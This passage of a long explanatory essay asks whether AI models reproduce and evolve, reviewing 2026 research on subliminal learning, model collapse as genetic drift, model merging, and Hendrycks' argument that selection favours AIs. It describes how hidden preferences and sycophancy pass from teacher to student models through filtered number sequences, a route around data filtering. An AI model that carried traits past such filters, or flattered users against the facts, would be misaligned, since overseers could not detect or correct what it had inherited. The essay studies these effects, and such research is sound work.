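$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x,\theta) - f(x,\theta_0+\Delta)\rVert^2$$

where $f(x,\theta)$ stands for the network's outputs on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the inputs. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original ones by about $J\Delta$, and the student's first step is approximately

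$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta$$

where $J^\top$ is $J$ with its rows and columns exchanged and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To find out whether this step goes toward the teacher, we multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results. This is their inner product, and it is positive if they point in broadly the same direction:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

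An average of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if, at this level of approximation, the teacher's change of weights has no effect on its outputs for the inputs used. The inputs do not have to concern owls, because the same table $J$ converts the teacher's change of weights into a change of outputs and the student's output error back into a change of weights.

If the student starts from other weights, there are two tables, $J_T$ for the teacher's starting point and $J_S$ for the student's. The step becomes

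$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[J_S^\top J_T]\,\Delta \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[J_S^\top d]$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two models' outputs before the teacher changed. The term with $d$ makes the student imitate the teacher's older behavior, which has nothing to do with the new trait. The other term carries the trait, but it now contains $J_S^\top J_T$ in place of $J^\top J$. Its inner product with $\Delta$ is no longer an average of squares and can be negative.

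A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the output $f = abx$ is enough to show this. The teacher starts at $(1, 1)$ and changes to $(1.1, 1.1)$, so for $x = 1$ its output rises from 1 to 1.21. Three students take one step toward that output with $\eta = 0.1$:

| Student's starting weights | Output before the step | First step | Inner product with the teacher's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (+0.021, +0.021) | +0.0042 |
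| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−0.021, −0.021) | −0.0042 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (+0.0105, +0.042) | +0.0053 |

All three students start with the same output as the original teacher, so $d$ is zero and only the change from $J^\top J$ to $J_S^\top J_T$ can matter. All three also improve at the task, since their outputs move toward 1.21. Suppose the hidden trait is the value of $a$, which rose in the teacher. It also rises in the student that started at $(1, 1)$, but it falls in the one that started at $(-1, -1)$, even though that student improved at the task. Averaging the weights of these two networks would also fail, because the resulting network's output would always be zero. In the third student, which started somewhere else, $a$ rises a little. Transfer is therefore still possible from a different start, but it isn't guaranteed.

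The theorem also covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many steps and find that part of the pull toward the teacher persists, though without the strict guarantee. Even if a student moves toward its teacher overall, it may not gain a particular trait. In the main owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from an instruction rather than a change in its weights, so there was no $\Delta$ for the student to follow. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that gained their trait through fine-tuning, which Cloud and colleagues also tested.

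Another experiment used a small image network with ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained only on the digits, but its extra outputs changed too, because they depended on the same hidden layers. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the extra outputs on images of random noise. It never received a picture of a digit or any of the teacher's digit ratings, yet it recognized digits well above chance. By contrast, Hinton and colleagues' student, which learned to recognize a 3 without having trained on one, had the teacher's ratings to learn from.

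Li and colleagues found that this experiment works only when teacher and student share an initialization. That makes sense because the student's digit outputs get no training, so they can work only if the hidden layers learn features that fit those untrained connections. A language model, by contrast, can already name owls before the teacher influences it, so any change that makes "owl" a more likely answer will produce the trait.

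### What carries the trait

In 2026, several groups tried to explain how a teacher can pass a preference to a student through numbers. Their explanations have different implications for whether the two models must be related.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to the signals passing between its layers. They found that an instruction to love cats changes these signals in much the same way as adding one such vector, and that training on the number sequences the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. Students gained almost none of the preference when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the sequences, and undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.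 The vectors also helped predict which traits would pass to students. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's preferences, and students did not acquire a preference for those animals either.

On this account, adding a vector has some effects that make sense to a reader, such as more talk of cats, and others specific to one model, such as a slight bias toward certain numbers. Filtering removes only the first kind. A model with different internal connections would not have the same bias, so it should learn little from the numbers. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether a model predicted another model's numbers better with its own vector for the same trait switched on. Olmo 3 7B became worse at predicting Qwen2.5's numbers, but when two fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B were compared, each version's vector helped it predict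 the other's numbers. This evidence about relatedness is indirect because the test measures prediction, not what a student learns.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) goes further and suggests treating the teacher as almost a random network when it writes numbers. Its preference for owls changes the numbers through accidental connections, and a student can pick up the preference from the numbers only if it has the same connections. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one of Google's Gemma models and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful connections carried the trait. The result supports accidental connections as one route, but the researchers acknowledge that it does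 not show they are the only one.

The two accounts agree that related models should have an advantage, but they disagree about the mechanism. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitate a steering vector only when the researchers had altered the teacher with one. Students whose teachers had received an instruction gained the preference at least as strongly but showed no such vector. The evidence also conflicts on whether the accidents are random. If they were, a teacher that prefers lions and one that prefers tigers need not produce similar numbers. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often gain traits related to the teacher's, and that these traits form clear clusters.

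Transfer also depends heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with adapters of different ranks (the rank sets how many weights the adapter has). A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Much smaller or larger adapters transferred them less well, and training all the weights did not transfer them at all. The prompt mattered too. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt opened with the standard introduction used in training, "You are Qwen", and in 13% without any introduction. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

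"Artifact" is too strong, since Tang and colleagues later got transfer while training all the weights of a small model. They needed plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight. AdamW, a common method that adjusts the step for each weight, failed at all eight learning rates they tried. But the sensitivity that Nief and colleagues describe is real. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe trained Llama 3.1 students that named the target animal almost every time. Since results can differ this much on one model, a failed transfer between two different models may have little to do with their initializations.

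Madl describes a route that does not depend on a shared initialization. A language model's last layer has a row of weights for each token, and tokens with similar rows tend to become more or less likely together. Madl removed one name from the loss, so the student had no direct training on it. The teacher's preference for that name still raised the probabilities it gave to tokens with similar rows. Learning those probabilities raised the student's probability for the missing name to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level. When Madl changed the name's row to make it independent of the rows similar to it, the effect almost disappeared. Random changes of the same size did not remove it. Separately trained language models arrange their tokens in similar ways, so this route can also work between them.

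Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, took a different route in Madl's experiments. It passed to students at about 63% of the teacher's strength, mainly through the hidden layers, and blocking similar tokens did not stop it. Madl concludes that what carries a trait depends on the trait and the experiment. If so, there may be no single answer to whether subliminal learning requires a shared initialization.

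### Changing one thing at a time

"Shared initialization" can mean two things. In the theorem, it means the last weights that teacher and student have in common. In the experiments with language models, those are the final weights of a trained base model. The term can also mean the random weights from which two base models began training. Two base models that share only their random starting weights have different weights by the time anyone fine-tunes them, so the theorem does not cover them.

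GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 differ in their random starting weights, training data, design and size, so when a trait fails to pass between them, it is unclear which difference is responsible. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported experiments that separate these factors. They used variants of Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights, and of the larger OLMo-1B. Some variants had the same random starting weights but were trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order. Others were trained on the same data from different starting weights.

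The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of them. The researchers measured the result by averaging the probability the student gave to the animal's name at the end of 50 new sentences. They repeated this with ten teachers for most pairs of base models and with 30 to 56 training settings for the students. Control students trained on numbers written by the unaltered base model.

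They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of base models. This standard is demanding, and it can detect transfer that occurs in only a minority of settings. The gains below are in percentage points, relative to a control with the same settings.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Gain exceeded by the top 5% of those runs |
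|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
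| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| **Different sizes or designs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Transfer occurred in every row, and even 19% is far above chance. Of the 26,879 runs in which both factors differed, 5,010 succeeded. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of treated and control students, 95% of the shuffles produced 586 or fewer successes among those runs. A gain of 0.8 points is small, but the untrained Pythia-160M models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, so it could double a preference or more.

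In both families, traits passed much more strongly when the teacher and student were the same model. In Pythia, sharing the random starting weights also helped, but sharing only the order of the data did not. In OLMo, the three mismatched groups did not differ significantly from one another, so sharing starting weights alone had no detectable benefit.

The families also differed in how much the transfer depended on the order of the numbers. To test whether the teacher's choice of numbers was enough without their order, the researchers replaced its lists with random draws that matched how often each number came first in its answers. These artificial lists still produced 40 to 92% of the usual transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's answers removed most of the effect,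 so the importance of order seems to vary from model to model.

In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher had acquired its preference from documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. With this method, variants of Pythia-160M passed preferences to each other in all four conditions, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. The preference also passed in 26 of 30 pairings of models that differed in size or family, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher made from its own base.

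These results are less surprising than the ones with numbers because the trait was less well hidden. The researchers removed text that mentioned animals, but the teacher could still give the word "bear" a higher probability at any point, and the student learned to match it. When they left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The experiments with numbers are therefore better evidence that a hidden trait can pass between unrelated models.

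That evidence comes mostly from small models and from simple preferences for animals, trees and colors. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also required long training that made the students somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, though this was hardly a problem in OLMo. Because the researchers searched many settings for any sign of transfer, the results show that it can happen, but not that it would be common in a company's normal distillation. The earlier failures between large chat models are still evidence about the settings in which they occurred.

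### Different seeds that were not different

While preparing these tests, Tang and colleagues discovered a problem with PolyPythia, a public set of models that includes repeated training runs of Pythia-160M. Three models labeled "weight-seed" are supposed to differ from the original only in their random starting weights. The researchers found that the saved weights differed from the original's at step 0 but matched them exactly at step 1. Apparently a reset had replaced the new weights before training had changed anything. The three models had therefore trained from the same starting weights as the original, on the same data in the same order. The main remaining effect of their different starts was on the optimizer's record of the first gradient, which it uses to set later steps.

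Any earlier experiment that used these three models to vary the starting weights failed to vary them. Whether or not traits transferred between the models, the result could not show whether transfer requires a shared start. This does not affect Cloud and colleagues' comparisons of GPT and Qwen models. For their own tests, Tang and colleagues trained two new models with different starting weights, and a third that repeated the original run for comparison.

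The mislabeled models are still useful evidence. By the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on data in a different order, and preferences passed between them much less well than within one model. The researchers also repeated the original run with the same starting weights, data order and version of the training software, but with eight processors instead of 32. Small numerical differences were enough to separate the two models, and transfer between them was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. In these experiments, the strongest and most reliable transfer through numbers came from a shared set of *trained* weights, which a common recipe does not provide.

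### Sending and receiving

A trait often passes between two models better in one direction than in the other. Tang and colleagues found pairs of the same size and design in which one model taught the other effectively but learned little from it. This suggests that kinship does not determine how well a trait passes, because if it did, the trait should pass about equally well in both directions.

To study the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to acquire one, the researchers used 13 checkpoints from a single training run of Pythia-160M, taken between steps 75,000 and 143,000. They made a teacher from each checkpoint, then trained students made from the same 13 checkpoints on each teacher's numbers. Little of the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from early checkpoints. Later checkpoints were generally better teachers and better students, but the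 two abilities did not develop together. The checkpoint at step 85,000, for example, was better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

A simple product describes most of the resulting grid:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\, b_s$$

The gain when checkpoint $t$ teaches checkpoint $s$, $M_{ts}$, is modeled as the product $a_t b_s$, where $a_t$ is how well $t$ transmits and $b_s$ is how well $s$ acquires. Suppose checkpoint A has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, while checkpoint B has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$. A teaching B gives 0.72, B teaching A gives 0.10, and A teaching a copy of itself gives only 0.16. A model can therefore teach a different checkpoint well even if it learns little from a copy of itself. Across 13 grids of teacher and student checkpoints, covering ten Pythia models and several animals, the product accounted for 85 to 97% of the variation in gain. Adding a term for how close together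 the two checkpoints were raised that to 95 to 98%. This extended formula also worked well for three of four OLMo training runs, but much less well for the fourth.

The separation was even clearer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In all 33 of these grids, teachers made from the checkpoint at step 2,000 passed their preference to students from step 8,000 or later. Almost nothing passed in the other direction, even though the later teachers had stronger preferences. The ability to transmit a preference appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire one appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Some of these grids paired checkpoints from the same training run, and even though those checkpoints were closely related, late teachers could hardly affect early students.

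### Hidden traits as evidence of descent

The slope used to measure heritability roughly measures the strength of this channel. Suppose fine-tuning raises a Pythia teacher's probability for an animal from about 1% to nearly 100%. If the student gains 35.3 percentage points, the typical successful result for the same model, the slope is about 0.36. If it gains 0.8 points, the typical successful result when starting weights and data order both differ, the slope is about 0.01. The average over all runs in the second case is lower still, because four fifths of them did not beat every control.

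A large gain is fairly good evidence that two Pythia models have the same base. Half of the successful same-model runs gained more than 35 points, while only 5% of the successful runs between models with different starting weights and data order gained more than 9.4 points. A small gain or a failure is poor evidence either way, because an unsuitable adapter, a different prompt, an early checkpoint or a trait that doesn't pass easily could cause it. The gap between related and unrelated models is narrower in OLMo, and it may disappear when students learn from probabilities.

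So subliminal learning cannot define descent, because it occurs between models with no common origin and can fail between checkpoints of a single run. Even if it did require a shared initialization, that would not make the teacher a parent. Cloud and colleagues' student got its initial weights from the base model, and it would have been just as closely related to the teacher if it had never trained on the teacher's numbers. Shared initial weights would show that the two models had a common source before that training. The student acquired its preference for owls later, from a teacher that was at most its sibling.

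## Models retrained from scratch on inherited data

Retraining from scratch is the clearest fresh start a model can have, because its weights begin as random numbers and keep none of the earlier model's structure. Anything the new model takes from its predecessor has to reach it through training data, outputs or methods. The students in the owl experiments, by contrast, started with the weights of a finished language model.

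Retraining from scratch also involves the longest development. Hintze estimates that the original training of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model by current standards, took about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With 600 million weights and 36 trillion tokens, that is roughly $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Copying the finished model only requires copying a file of a little over a gigabyte.

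A model retrained from scratch often has no obvious parent. Olmo Hybrid took over most of Olmo 3's settings and some of its data, but the Allen Institute's staff had chosen those settings and collected that data. If they had lost Olmo 3's weights beforehand, they could probably have trained Olmo Hybrid in much the same way. Olmo 3 is therefore a poor candidate for a parent under Godfrey-Smith's starting analysis. It is more accurate to call the two models products of one changing recipe. A network trained on its predecessor's outputs is different, because the predecessor has to exist to produce them.

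### One recipe, two random seeds

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, which are generated from a number called a seed. If a laboratory runs the same recipe twice with different seeds, the finished models will have different weights but may behave almost identically.

Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same task from different random starts, then averaged their weights. The averaged network's error rate was 0.04 higher than that of the separate networks. When he renumbered and rescaled one network's units to match the other's before averaging, the gap fell to 0.001, so the two networks were nearly the same apart from the order and scale of their units. For pairs that had learned conflicting labels for the same images, the gap was about 0.50 both before and after matching. Large language models are harder to match in this way, and hidden preferences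 pass much less reliably between models with different starts than between models with the same start. Two large models trained with the same recipe may therefore differ in ways that renumbering does not remove.

Whether the two models are siblings or one type built twice depends on what the next model takes from them. If the laboratory simply runs the recipe again, "one type built twice" is the better description, because the new model will be no closer to one run than to the other. The differences due to the seeds are not passed on, much as identical twins do not pass on the differences between their fingerprints. If the laboratory trains the next model on one run's outputs, that run's peculiarities can persist, and it makes sense to treat the runs as two individuals that can have different descendants. To be siblings, they also need a common parent, such as a teacher model whose text both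 learned from. Two models trained only on human writing have no such parent.

### Language models rebuilt in every generation

Hintze built a system in which every model starts from random weights but still has exactly one parent. Each organism is a tiny language model, as in his weight-copying experiment, but here the genome is a short text, and the child inherits nothing else. The text is a computer program that the child learns to write.

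A surrounding system, the box, runs the program. The program builds a network with random weights and trains it on the text until the network can produce the whole text. The box then gives the trained network an opening phrase and records what it writes, one character at a time. Each character is partly a random choice, so the network sometimes makes errors, which are the mutations. The new text becomes the genome of the next generation. The box prevents the child's program from reading the parent's weights, so the child cannot copy them.

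In one line of descent, each model wrote 20 texts per generation, and 14 or 15 of them were exact copies. All the errors stopped the program from working, as almost any change to it would. To find out whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added comments to the program, which computers ignore when they run it. When one copy had an error in a comment, all 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

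He next asked whether selection could improve a bad copier. He designed an ancestor with about 27,000 weights, which learned so slowly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines that together set the network's size and the details of its training, so a mutation could change these settings slightly without breaking the program. Each organism in a population of 100 could use 40 trillion operations. Its own training used some of them, and each offspring took another trillion. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation.

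Two mutations account for the improvement:

| Organism | Cost of its own training, in trillions of operations | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With one mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Each mutation deleted a line break and so disabled two of the 48 lines. One made the network slightly wider, which increased the computation needed for training. The organism had fewer offspring as a result, but far more of them were exact copies. The other mutation raised the learning rate. The population nearly died out at the start, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms worked in each of three generations. After 16 generations, exact copying had reached 92%, and all 88 working organisms had inherited both mutations. This was one population of very small networks, but the sequence of events is clear enough to show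 that selection caused the change.

Training serves as development here in Griesemer's sense of gaining the capacity to reproduce, since a new network can write a text from which the box can build another only after it has been trained. The genome specifies a way of arriving at the trained weights, not the weights themselves. Both successful mutations worked by changing how the network developed, which is possible because each new network is trained from scratch.

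Selecting for speed alone can remove the development that reproduction needs. In an earlier population, Hintze gave organisms more offspring the less computation their training used. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. When he selected for both accurate copying and low computation, one line cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold and continued to reproduce. Development can therefore become very short, though this line still needed some.

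The same inherited text can also lead to different abilities, depending on the training. Hintze gave one genome 100 questions with their answers. A network trained only on the genome as a whole could write out all 100 lines but could not answer any of the questions when given them separately. When the program also trained the network on each question by itself, the network answered all 100. Nothing in this lineage selected for correct answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the network answered 84 questions.

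Among the models that start from random weights, these networks are the best example of reproduction because they have a definite parent, a long development relative to their size, and variation that their descendants inherit. Olmo Hybrid differs from them because Olmo 3 did not write the recipe that produced it.

### When each model learns from the last

Hintze's networks had to pass on one short text, whereas a general language model has to pass on a wide range of knowledge, some of which it rarely expresses. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported model collapse, the loss of rare material when each model trains on its predecessor's output. Gilestro shows that model collapse, in its simplest form, is a process that population geneticists have studied for almost a century.

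A model's knowledge can be represented as a list of items, each with a probability. A parent produces $n$ samples, and the child's probabilities are the frequencies of the items in those samples. An item that doesn't appear in them is lost. This is the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last and variants disappear by chance, without selection, as surnames do in small villages.

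Gilestro measures diversity by the chance that two samples drawn at random are different items:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

$H$ is 0.5 for two equally common items and zero for a single item. With $n$ samples per generation, each generation loses on average a fraction $1/n$ of the remaining diversity. If $n$ is 200, 61% of the original diversity remains after 100 generations and 8% after 500.

Real data can replace what drift removes. If each generation adds $m$ samples from a fixed, real source with diversity $H^*$, diversity settles at

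$$H_{\text{eq}} = H^* \, \frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2}$$

With $n = 200$, one real sample gives $400/601$, or about two thirds of the source's diversity. Ten real samples give $4{,}090/4{,}300$, or about 95%. Surprisingly, the results are almost the same if the parent supplies 2 million samples instead of 200. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the formula reduces to

$$H_{\text{eq}} \approx H^* \, \frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

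and $n$ drops out. A larger sample from the parent dilutes the real data, but it also slows the drift, and the two effects cancel. What matters is the number of real samples and not their share of the total. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too isolated.

Common items dominate this measure of diversity, so keeping 95% of it does not mean keeping 95% of the knowledge. An item that makes up one in 10,000 real samples has a 0.1% chance of appearing among ten. Even with 10,000 real samples per generation, the chance is only 63%. Gilestro found that choosing the data helps. When he took a fixed number of real samples from one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he spread the samples over all ten.

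This model matches Wright–Fisher exactly only because the child copies frequencies and does nothing else. Real networks also have biases. The networks that Gilestro trained to generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts but also kept errors. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. After 15 generations, with a fresh network trained each time on the previous one's images, only one of the original 30 kinds of handwritten digit was left. With about 10% real digits in each generation, all 30 remained.

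Research since the first studies of model collapse has made it look more manageable. Gilestro cites findings that retaining a tenth of the original data left only minor damage, and that models did not collapse when developers added each generation's output to the old data instead of replacing it. But he also cites a proof that even a small, fixed share of machine-written data can stop larger training sets from closing the remaining gap to real data. Collapse is also hard to reverse. In his simulation, a line of models that used its own impoverished output as its standard did not recover the lost items, even when later given real data.

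Drift matters to the question of descent because it changes a line of models even if nobody prefers one model to another. A trait that makes no difference to fitness can still become universal among retrained models or vanish from them.

### More than one parent

A new network can also learn from the averaged outputs of several parents. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this idea to argue against Darwin that if every cross halves a rare, useful trait, the trait will disappear before selection can spread it. The objection fails because a child inherits a given gene whole or not at all.

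Averaging the parents' outputs brings back Jenkin's problem. Suppose only one of four parents still produces a rare item, which makes up one in 10,000 of its samples, and the child learns from 1,000 samples. If the child learns from one parent chosen at random, it has a 25% chance of getting that parent and then about a 9.5% chance of seeing the item, or 2.4% overall. If it learns from the average of all four, the item is always in the mixture but is four times rarer, so the chance of seeing it barely improves, to 2.5%. Averaging helps much more with common items. For an item that makes up 1% of its holder's samples, it raises the chance from 25% to 92%.

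Keeping each parent's strongest contribution avoids the dilution but requires knowing which parent is right about what. Gilestro compared the two approaches using language models specialized in different tasks. The models were all adapters on a shared base model, so they did not start from scratch. On hard tasks, a model with the specialists' averaged weights scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. On easier tasks, merged models outscored all of their parents, with 0.65 against 0.59 for a small base model and 0.87 against 0.81 for a larger one.

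Repeated merging was riskier in his experiment with inherited adapters, in which three lines each learned six skills over six generations. Lines that never merged reached 0.80 accuracy across all six skills. Lines that had to average their weights with another line's every generation rose to 0.65 and then fell to 0.27. Lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66, and lines that merged only when it improved the result reached 0.79.

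The contradictory training that harms merged models can be as simple as teaching one line of models to answer a kind of question with "yes" or "no" and another to answer it with "1" or "2". Across 39 pairs of specialists, the more often two parents disagreed, the more accuracy their merged model lost, although the correlation was moderate (0.45). The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relationship to the accuracy lost. But contradictions do not explain when the six-generation lines collapsed, since the timing of the collapse did not shift to match when the conflicting skills were taught earlier or later.

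A merged model has several known parents, but a model trained on a large collection of web text may have learned from the output of hundreds of earlier models, in unknown proportions. Whether models trained this way can evolve by natural selection depends on whether selection needs definite parents.

### Does selection need parents?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection does not require reproduction. He gives three conditions for it: individuals vary, later ones tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He calls the resemblance "retention" and says AI systems meet this condition as long as earlier generations influence later ones in any way. He includes models trained from scratch, because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments. He compares this to the way ideas and web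 browsers evolve, with rivals imitating whatever works.

Hendrycks supports the claim with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between two populations. He writes that it requires only similarity between successive versions and not copying or reproduction. In symbols, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

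Here $z$ is an ancestor's value for the trait, $w$ is its number of descendants, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between its descendants' average value and its own. A bar means an average over the ancestors. The left-hand side is the total change in the average. The first term on the right is the part due to selection, which is positive if ancestors with more of the trait have more descendants. The second term is the part due to descendants differing from their ancestors.

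Hendrycks is right that the equation does not mention reproduction. The geneticist George Price, who devised it, considered selection distinct from reproduction and applied the concept to inanimate objects too, according to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018). But the equation does not require similarity either. Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that it holds even if descendants are nothing like their ancestors. It does require that descendants be assigned to ancestors, because otherwise $w$ and $\Delta z$ have no values.

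A small example shows what depends on the assignment. Suppose there are two old models. A never refuses a certain kind of request and B always does, so the average refusal rate is 0.5. Four new models refuse at rates of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, an average of 0.7. The total change is +0.2, however we assign the new models:

| Who descends from whom | Part due to selection | Part due to descendants differing from ancestors |
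|---|---|---|
| A has the 0.2 model, B has the other three | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Each new model descends equally from A and B | 0 | +0.20 |
| B has the 1.0 model, A has the other three | −0.25 | +0.45 |

If we don't know which row is correct, we can't tell whether selection favored refusal, opposed it or had no effect. We can still see that refusals have become more common, but we can't explain why, and we have no basis for predicting whether the trend will continue if developers stop changing how they train models.

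Retention "in any way" is also too weak a condition, because a shared environment can produce resemblance without inheritance. Hendrycks says that reused data and training environments shape a new model as their environment shapes humans. Suppose two companies' models differ in how much they flatter users, and both companies train their next models on the same human writing with the same methods. The new models will resemble the old ones in many respects. But if both new models flatter users to the same degree, the relative popularity of the old models makes no difference to the next generation. Selection has a lasting effect only if successors resemble their own predecessors more than they resemble other models of the earlier generation, or if the more successful models contribute more to a common pool.

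### Successors trained on a common pool

Models can pass on traits through a shared pool of text even if no new model has a single parent. Suppose model A puts a list in every answer and model B never does, and people use A four times as much, so A has written 80% of the machine-written text on the web. Ten laboratories each train a new model on this text, and all ten models use lists in 80% of their answers. The average rate of list use across models has risen from 50% to 80% because people used A more than B.

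Frank allows fractional assignments, so we can credit A with 80% of each new model and B with 20%. A then has eight descendants and B has two, and the Price equation attributes the whole rise of 0.3 to selection. Borgstede's *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) develops a version in which any individual can be related to any other by a degree between 0 and 1. In honeybees, a daughter would be related to each parent by 0.5 and a son to his mother by 1, since males have no father. The same equation covers the influence of teachers on students, although Borgstede concedes that measuring influence will often be hard. To measure A's influence on a language model, one could retrain the model without A's text and see what changes, but each test would require another full training run.

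So selection needs parents to have shares in a model's descent, but it doesn't need each model to have a single parent. However, pooling also brings back Jenkin's problem. All ten new models have inherited the same mixture, so they no longer differ in any way that the pool could pass on, and selection can't continue until new differences arise.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau avoids this blending. *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes it in order to reject it. A researcher makes bacteria that cannot reproduce and exposes them to a poison. She counts the survivors of each type, enters the proportions in a spreadsheet, and builds a new population with the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates. The population retains the effects of selection even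 though no bacterium has a parent.

Zhang and Li object that there is no biological link between one generation and the next, and that the researcher does all the work. They compare the bacterial population to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people underwater. The first objection has little force for models, because a pattern can pass from one model to another without a biological link. Zhang and Li also limit their argument to biology. The swimmer comparison is more relevant, since people also do the work of making models. But the fact that the bacteria cannot evolve unaided does not settle whether the whole arrangement, including the researcher, can produce adaptations.

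A more serious limitation of the spreadsheet is that it can only change the proportions of types that already exist. Zhang and Li distinguish this weak kind of selection from the kind that builds complex adaptations out of many small improvements. Pierrick Bourrat's simulations in *From Survivors to Replicators* show selection in populations with neither heredity nor reproduction, but Zhang and Li note that he too thinks complex adaptations need some form of reproduction, because a population that only loses members will die out before such adaptations can evolve.

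Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, disagrees, arguing that improvements can accumulate in a single thing that never reproduces, provided that its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and changes are not so frequent that they destroy earlier gains. His example is a single lock with 23 lettered wheels. At one guess per second, guessing the whole combination at once would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays in place once it is right, ten minutes is enough.

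A laboratory's training recipe could meet these conditions. The staff try changes, keep those that produce better models and drop the rest, so improvements accumulate in the recipe even if no model is the parent of another. This fits Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid well, except that the staff choose many of their changes for good reasons and not at random. Arthur also counts the training of a single neural network as cumulative selection on its weights. That stretches "random variation", because each training step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error, and only the choice of data is random. But if he is right, selection in this broad sense occurs within one model's development as well as between models. Hendrycks can then claim selection without reproduction, but finding selection would not settle whether a retrained model is a new individual, an offspring or neither.

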